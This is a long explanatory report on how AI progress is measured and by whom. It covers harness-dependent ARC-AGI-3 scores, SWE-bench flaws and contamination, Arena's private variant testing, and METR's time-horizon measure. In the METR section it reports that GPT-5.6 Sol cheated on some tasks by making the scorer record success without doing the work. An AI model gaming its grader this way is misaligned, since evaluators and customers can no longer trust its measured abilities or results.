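# Who should measure AI progress: developers, governments or independent researchers

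## What measuring AI progress involves and who can do each part

Measuring AI progress means finding out what artificial intelligence systems can do, how reliably they do it and how fast both are changing. Most of this work concerns general-purpose models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of data and can then write text, produce software or operate a computer. A few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable models and produce most of the evidence about them. Government bodies and independent researchers (in universities, nonprofits and specialist firms) produce the rest, often with models, data or money from a developer.

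Governments want this evidence because they have to decide whether and when to regulate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, calls the policymaker's problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed to preventable damage.

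Some of the delay comes from immature science, and some from developers holding information that others lack. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models did in internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good reasons such as security. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Outsiders can't simply repeat the work, either. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

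A government can ease the dilemma a little by acting to improve the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends "evidence-generating policy", and its proposals include disclosure rules and a system for reporting harmful events. The report also accepts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparison as evidence, so a legislature need not wait for harm to occur. But somebody has to produce those tests, and the legislature has to know how far to trust them.

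### One model, one benchmark, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of machine intelligence, published results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. The tasks in ARC-AGI-3 are small turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out by playing.

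OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one run and 99.9% in another. The runs differed mainly in the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same bare interface for every company's models, and it lets a model carry only its own written notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long sessions. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The lower score, from the Standard harness, measures how Astra compares with other models under equal conditions, while the higher one measures how well it can do with OpenAI's own features.

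Elicitation is testers' term for using prompts, tools and computing time to get a model's best performance. Within the Standard harness alone, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at the "low" reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. A tester who had stopped at "low" would have greatly underestimated the model, and readers could not have detected the mistake from the score itself.

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, and a benchmark is one kind. Experts may also probe a model by hand. In an uplift study, researchers compare how people perform a task with and without the model's help.

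### The steps of a measurement

Measuring AI progress involves choosing the question, building the test, getting access to the model, running the test with enough effort to elicit the model's abilities, interpreting the result, publishing it and acting on it. No party is well placed to do all of these.

Governments have the best claim to choose what question a measurement should answer, since they know which decisions are pending, but they often lack a technical account of how harm would come about. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes work on these accounts, known as threat models, as being at an early stage. Developers do some threat modelling in-house, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), neither they nor their outside evaluators usually publish it in much detail. Independent researchers can choose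 any question they have the money and access to study. In practice, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers largely decide what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results.

Independent researchers have done well at building tests. ARC Prize designed its own games and tried them on about 500 members of the public to establish how many moves people need. Benchmark questions that leak into training data inflate later scores, which is a reason to hold tasks back, as ARC Prize does with the semi-private set used for Astra's results. Governments have classified knowledge and staff with the clearance to use it. This matters for tests of dangerous skills because a tester may have to prompt the model to carry out parts of weapons development,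 as Bengio and colleagues point out.

Developers' greatest advantage is access. Most outside evaluators get what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls black-box access, which lets them send inputs to a model and read its outputs but not look inside it. Most have also had no view of a developer's live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), though METR, a nonprofit evaluator, carried out an assessment inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) links limited access to false negatives, in which a test misses a dangerous capability. It also warns that a third party with enough access could leak proprietary information, though it considers this unlikely. Governments, unlike independent researchers, can pass laws that compel a company to hand over information.

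Running the test takes money and know-how. ARC Prize's listed costs for testing Astra at six reasoning settings in each of two harnesses total about $358,000 for this one benchmark. A university group would struggle to do that for every release. Developers have the computing power, and they know their models' quirks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* traced an earlier model's poor results to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of long sessions. Changing two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but its explanation was specific enough for others to check. Outsiders who accept such help give up some visibility into the model. ARC Prize, for example, can preserve Astra's hidden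 reasoning from one request to the next but cannot read it.

A score then needs interpreting, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between models' results in tests before release and their behaviour in the world. They cite a study in which models tuned to sound warm had rates of errors, such as endorsing false beliefs, 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models, yet scored about as well on benchmarks. Developers hold the usage records that could help close the gap. Governments can compare results with national statistics, and independent researchers are more detached from the product. Outsiders can still be careless, however. After Astra's release, many outlets compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model, although the two figures came from different harnesses. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admitted that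 it had made the same comparison.

Developers decide what to publish about their own tests, usually in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that some of these cards mention outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods. Researchers who work through an ordinary customer account can publish without asking anyone, but they risk account suspension or legal retaliation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) discusses "safe harbour" agreements that would protect those who test in good faith. Evaluators with privileged access are usually limited instead by the conditions attached to that access. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and Kalkar and colleagues already report tensions over what those evaluators may publish. A government body may also have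 to withhold findings that involve national security or a company's secrets.

At the last step, independent researchers can do little except try to persuade others to act. A developer can immediately postpone a release or add safeguards. It also decides how much risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues know of no established mechanism for validating that decision before release. A government can overrule the developer if the law allows it, but major legislation typically takes years, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

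### Four kinds of dependence

Outsiders can depend on a developer for access, money, staff and the definition of what they measure. Fixing one of these dependencies may not fix the others.

OpenAI's safety framework clearly shows how outside researchers depend on developers for access. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI commits to working with third parties only if it deems that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The company therefore decides whether to invite anyone, and whether to invite them again. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work by Whittaker to describe how researchers feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, even when nobody censors them.

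Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. For each project, they asked who designed the test and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access it ran on. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources had partial independence at most. This result follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes freedom from a supplier's veto. Their second body of evidence is less open to this objection. In three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. For one of these tests, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record does not show it running a model. A government body can therefore take part in an evaluation and still rely on others for the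 resources to carry it out.

Kalkar and colleagues distinguish evaluations that a developer merely agrees to from those that it commissions and pays for. Payment can create a conflict of interest. A developer that invites outsiders without paying them avoids that conflict, but gives them little incentive to do the work and may still restrict what they report. Foundation grants help. Adan and colleagues treat them as resources under the evaluator's own control while the grant lasts, and free credits from a provider as only partly so. An evaluator with a generous grant still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

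Outside evaluators also depend on developers for staff, though this gets less attention. Bengio and colleagues observe that some public and academic institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research. Developers employ many of the people with the necessary skills. Outside evaluators also need the company's engineers to arrange access and answer questions. *Expanding External Access* lists the strain on the company's internal capacity among the drawbacks of wider access.

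A tester's dependence on a company may be hardest to notice when the company defines what is measured. Adan and colleagues separate the authority to set an evaluation's framework (what counts as harm, which metrics and automatic scorers to use) from the lesser authority to contribute tasks within it. If an outside tester adopts a company's own list of risks and thresholds, the company has set the framework, even if the tester then works freely. Astra's 99.9% score is a milder case, because ARC Prize measured it under conditions that OpenAI had partly designed. ARC Prize dealt with this by labelling the harness and publishing the other score beside it.

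### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic offered an early plan for dividing the work. The call for public measurement therefore came partly from someone who worked at an AI developer.

Under their plan, governments make the core decisions, set each project's objectives and keep the central infrastructure, such as combined datasets and search tools, in public hands. Universities and companies do some of the work through grants or contracts, especially where it needs deeper expertise. The plan's reasons for building capacity inside government are that results are more likely to fit policy if the people who measure are close to the people who decide, that the public service gains staff who understand the technology and can advise other departments, and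 that it acquires tools it can reuse with less reliance on third parties.

Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time. Their main example is face recognition. *Gender Shades*, a one-off audit published by two academics in 2018, found that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its product in response. The audit had drawn on a dataset and methods from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, and in 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to turn such occasional audits into a continuous stream of results. The episode is good evidence for sharing the work, since academics used a public agency's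 tools to find a fault, though it concerned products that were already on sale.

The authors also recognized that their plan could fail if a government funded a measurement body with no real connection to the officials who make decisions. They therefore advised starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy need and a named group of officials. Their suggestions included competitions to find flaws in widely used vision systems, and tracking who controls the computing power, data and talent behind AI.

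Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would deploy harmful products that officials had no means of dealing with, surprises would lead to hurried laws, and the private sector would fund measurement that served narrow commercial interests. The last prediction looks partly right, since Kalkar and colleagues describe independent evaluation in 2026 as reliant on the goodwill of a few companies. Even so, not every outside measure serves commercial interests. ARC Prize, for example, published the 7.8% figure that puzzled OpenAI's researchers.

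The proposal is weakest on access. According to a footnote, governments would analyse commercially available systems and seek no more information than an ordinary customer gets. That was easier to defend in 2021, when outsiders could also read openly published research and estimate computing power from papers. Companies now have more capable systems internally, so a government on those terms would learn of some capabilities only after release. *The Closing Window* goes much further, calling for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and for whistleblower protection. It argues that a company could otherwise train a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing that it existed. The European Union and some American states have begun to write similar duties into law. Mandatory reports would still come from the developer, so a government would need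 its own testers, or independent ones, to check them.

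## SWE-bench, Arena and ARC-AGI-3: scores that developers choose and report

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores, and most outsiders learn from that table how much better the new model is. The company picks the benchmarks, often runs them itself and decides which results to publish. Some scores may be false because a test marked correct work as wrong or because the model had already seen the answers. Others may be accurate but misleading because the company took many measurements and published the best one. Repairing a test can correct a false score but not selective reporting, which readers can judge only if they know what else the company measured.

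### SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. Its problems come from twelve open-source Python projects, and each involves a fault that somebody reported and a programmer later fixed. The model receives the original report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests used to judge it. The fix has to pass all of these tests, some of which fail on the old code because of the fault, while others check that nothing else has broken.

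This makes grading cheap and automatic, but the programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, and another correct fix may fail them. To remove the bad problems, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems in 2024, and it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Other developers adopted it as a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI also tracks this ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that guides its decisions about dangerous capabilities, so errors in the benchmark could affect those decisions as well as marketing.

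The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. The auditors took the 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the problems (59.4%). In about 49, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a working repair that used any other name failed. In about 26 more, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

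Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, so a perfect programmer would score 83.6% if none of them could be passed honestly. But OpenAI calls them "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model may sometimes guess an unstated name from the conventions in the surrounding code. A score above 84% therefore shows that a model passed some of the flawed problems, but not whether it did so through skill, luck or prior knowledge. Models with lower scores may have passed flawed problems too. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. A model that passed 31 flawed problems and scored 80.9% overall would have solved about 89% of the sound ones, so the same score can overstate its ability on the flawed problems and understate its ability on the sound ones.

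OpenAI found a clue to those 31 successes in GPT-5.2's private reasoning. The tests for one problem from the web framework Django required a parameter that the description did not ask for. The model recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1, which suggests it had learned of the change from material published after the fix. Testers call this contamination, which means that the training data included questions, answers or closely related material, so the model can remember what it should have to work out.

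To see how far the contamination went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the set, over as many as 15 turns. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a second automated judge checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. Gemini reproduced one problem and its fix when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI published examples from each model but did not report how many problems each could reproduce. The evidence that contamination occurred is convincing, but it doesn't show how many points contamination added to each model's score.

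OpenAI had advantages as the developer. It could read reasoning that it hides from customers, pay for dozens of attempts at each problem, and hire enough engineers to debate the results. In principle, it could also search its own training data, which no outsider can do. But its questioning also worked on Claude and Gemini, where OpenAI was an outsider, so an independent group with enough money could do the same.

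OpenAI's engineers also chose to examine the problems that o3 tended to fail, so they were likely to find overly strict tests that had lowered models' scores. Tests lax enough to pass a wrong repair would mostly be among the 362 problems they left out. The questioning about contamination partly made up for this, since it exposed unearned points in the scores of models, including OpenAI's own.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and told other developers to use SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but less of it, and no model could reproduce a complete official repair from memory. Independent testers also switched. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the nonprofit's public dashboard would now use the new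 benchmark and run every model in the same setup. This guards against companies choosing conditions that flatter their models, but it doesn't correct flaws in the tasks themselves.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after about five months because many of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer study. Software agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of these as broken, and a separate group of engineers classed 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole set was broken.

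Meanwhile, the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of those. Some will have been easy to pass, because this audit also counted tasks as broken if their tests accept incomplete repairs, a fault the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark. That fault raises scores, while overly strict tests lower them, so these figures don't give a simple ceiling like the 83.6% for Verified.

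Outsiders had found problems earlier. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared the day after OpenAI's recommendation. One participant in the discussion says they audited the entire set, found 15% to 24% of the problems unsolvable, and told the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings after catching models copying solutions from the projects' stored histories. OpenAI was well placed to find faults in these tests, but it was not always the first to find them, and its endorsement had helped to spread Pro.

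### Private testing on Arena

Arena began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Because visitors judge the answers themselves, there is no answer key to leak. They also bring new requests every day, so the test can change as people use AI in new ways.

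Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports and games. It gives each AI model a strength, β, and assumes that model A beats model B with probability e^βA / (e^βA + e^βB). Arena then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Two models can be compared without being matched directly, because their results against common opponents link them. Arena's scores follow the rating scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests.

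The method assumes that the results it receives are a fair sample. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's dealings with large developers broke this assumption. The study combined records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies could enter several unreleased variants of a model under false names, see how each one did, and put only their preferred version on the public leaderboard. Meta had 27 private variants on the main Arena shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google had 10 in the first quarter of that year. No academic laboratory had any. According to the abstract of the conference version, Meta made only one model public after its 27 tests, and that model ranked second.

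Taking the best of several scores raises the expected result even if every variant is equally good. Each score is the model's true strength plus some luck in who voted and what they asked, so the highest score tends to belong to a lucky variant. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

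The size of the effect in practice is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports inconsistent results. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. The gain depends heavily on how much the variants' scores differ. For normally distributed scores, the best of 20 is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The error margins for the two identical copies imply a standard deviation of roughly 10 points from luck alone, so the best of 20 identical copies would score about 19 points too high on average. Real variants also differ in quality, so a company choosing among them can gain more.

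LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated that 50 private tests would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this bias would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores were consistent. LMArena also denied favouring any provider, saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could enter as many variants as Arena had room for.

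Arena is right that the margins overlap, but a company that picks the higher of two statistically equal scores still gets the higher place. Its point about new votes is stronger, because luck in the early votes will average out if the published model keeps facing new voters. But new votes won't remove the advantage of choosing the variant that visitors really like best. Arena regards that choice as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. It is a benefit if the qualities that please Arena's visitors also make a model useful, but a company with 27 attempts can tune a model to please visitors without making it more useful.

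Something similar had happened with Llama 4. The high-ranking entry was an experimental version of the Maverick model that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, so the votes, though real, were for a different model from the one the public could download. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted Arena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" and that Arena would add the downloadable version. Willison was disappointed with Arena's first reply to Singh and colleagues, which stressed that Arena published a score only for the model a company released. He thought this skipped over the main problem, which was that companies could discard their other scores without publishing them.

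Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in a small model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. Unlike SWE-bench's answers, ArenaHard's had not leaked, but the model had practised on similar requests. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

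The two sides also disagreed about what share of the platform's activity involved open models, which anyone can download. Arena put it at 40.9% and criticized the paper for reporting 8.8%. But the paper counted fully open-source models separately from those that release only their trained weights, and its figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Singh and colleagues had a stake in their findings. Most of them worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after concluding that Arena was showing one of their models too rarely. They disclosed this, and they ran their own private variants only for the experiments. Their position may have made them more inclined to find unfairness, but they also learned about the private tests by competing on Arena.

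Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 Arena has marked the scores of models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. In May 2026 it corrected for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left in one kind of contest. By April 2026, Arena's policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), required companies that wanted a score shown before release to confirm in writing that the tested model was the one they would sell. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.

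Arena has not adopted the paper's first recommendation, to make every score public with no right to withdraw it. In a copy from late October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating settles, but nobody can stop the testing of a released model once it starts. The newer rules deal fairly well with early luck and substituted models, but readers still can't see how many attempts preceded a score.

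Companies that Arena ranks have also become its customers. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it earned its revenue by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with. By June those sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million (Constantin, 2026). These sales don't show that money has improved any company's ranking, and Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data so that others can check them. But a rule that forced companies to reveal their failed variants would now apply to Arena's paying customers.

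### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

On the day Astra launched, ARC Prize published both of the model's ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features. Memory seems to explain most of the gap. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result with the Standard harness. On games it solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) with the Provider Adapter. These results fit what OpenAI found in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

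OpenAI stressed the higher figure, announcing at the start of *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A table further down compares that with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote states that Astra ran on OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings, but not that the other two scores came from the standard harness. ARC Prize reported both figures in the first sentence of its summary.

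OpenAI had a reasonable case for its harness, because it uses the same settings in its own products and any programmer who builds on its models can switch them on. Anyone deciding whether to buy Astra, or worried about the most it could do, would want to know how it performs with those settings. In a like-for-like comparison, however, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is already a very large improvement. Claude's score also depended on the harness. The Next Web reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

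ARC Prize's full table shows how much each choice contributed. OpenAI's post discloses that it reports the best score from any effort setting. With the Provider Adapter, this selection made little difference, since Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at the lower "high" setting. The choice of harness added about 37 points. ARC Prize has promised to report results from both harnesses from now on, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes between them.

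Readers had no comparable table for many of the other scores in OpenAI's post, and some of those scores changed after publication. The Next Web reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies and found five altered figures. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A rival's result on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the harness and the run.

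Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, used the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. They also complained that the system card did not even give the number of questions in the internal test of false statements. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thought the changes could be innocent, because models and grading often change in the last hours before a launch. He suggested requiring companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

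## METR's time horizon, Epoch's index and FrontierMath: measures made by nonprofits

Policymakers who want to know how fast AI is improving need to compare models released years apart, but most benchmarks become too easy to allow this. Two American nonprofits, METR and Epoch AI, make the best-known measures designed for such comparisons. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, and Epoch, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index. Epoch also runs FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it intended to stay difficult for years. Neither organisation sells a frontier model, but both depend partly on the companies that do.

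### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because benchmark percentages are hard to relate to human work. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than the person.

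METR first measures how long people take to complete its tasks. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and an automatic scorer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task for faults.

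METR then connects the model to a harness, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model several times on each task in the main set. Software and human reviewers look for attempts in which the model cheated. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, METR's formula for the probability of success can be written as

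p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

Real curves can be much flatter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon is less than a tenth of the 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.6. The 27-minute figure is more useful to someone who needs work done correctly four times out of five.

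METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026. The values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except those for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured later.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
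| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 to 66 hours |

By METR's estimate, the time horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time is 131 days if the trend starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. The starting year matters a great deal for planning, because a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows less than fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about seventeenfold.

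Some of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better but acknowledges that they probably measure something slightly different.

### Errors in the horizon and errors in the trend

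In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty on large values of β had made every curve a little too flat. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. The January values in the table predate this correction.

The same analysis shows how sensitive the curve is to failures on very short tasks, which Opus 4.6 occasionally had. When a METR researcher changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change improved its results. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply, so it crossed 50% sooner.

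A few tasks can also change the result. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from five public machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The researcher thought the high scores looked legitimate because the model is generally good at this kind of work, but METR had to rely on Anthropic's word about the training.

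The human times are uncertain too. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By its own analysis, about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

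These problems affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

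An error that grows with task length would be worse. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could change. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened and has asked METR for the data. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A steady doubling time therefore does not necessarily mean steady progress, because raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

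*You're gonna need a bigger boat* objects that the confidence intervals are too wide to separate models that plainly differ, such as GPT-4 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The objection is partly right when people infer a new trend from one or two points. But the intervals mostly show how much a score might change with a different set of tasks. Two models that attempt the same tasks share much of that uncertainty, so METR could compare them more precisely than their overlapping intervals suggest.

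### Where METR's tasks ran out

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs long tasks that the model fails. No task in the January suite takes a person more than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. The journalist Timothy B. Lee pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that this left METR with little evidence for the upper end of its estimate. METR's David Rein wrote of the result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

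In May 2026, 99 days after publishing the enlarged suite, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a further difficulty in June by cheating on some tasks, meaning that it got the scorer to record a success without doing the work as intended. Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. An intermediate treatment gave 71 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is at least nine times as long as any task in the suite, so it depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. The lowest may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks as intended if it had not found a shortcut. No statistical rule can settle how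 to count these attempts, because a regulator worried about what a model could do and a customer who needs honest work have reason to count them differently.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of measurements that METR published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse when the work called for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

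Critics had long said that the older tasks were too tidy. Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that they were unrealistic and that METR had timed a small, biased sample of people. METR concedes much of the criticism about realism. Its tasks need no knowledge of an existing project, so METR compares a model with a new hire or a freelancer rather than an experienced employee. It also says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate a day of professional work.

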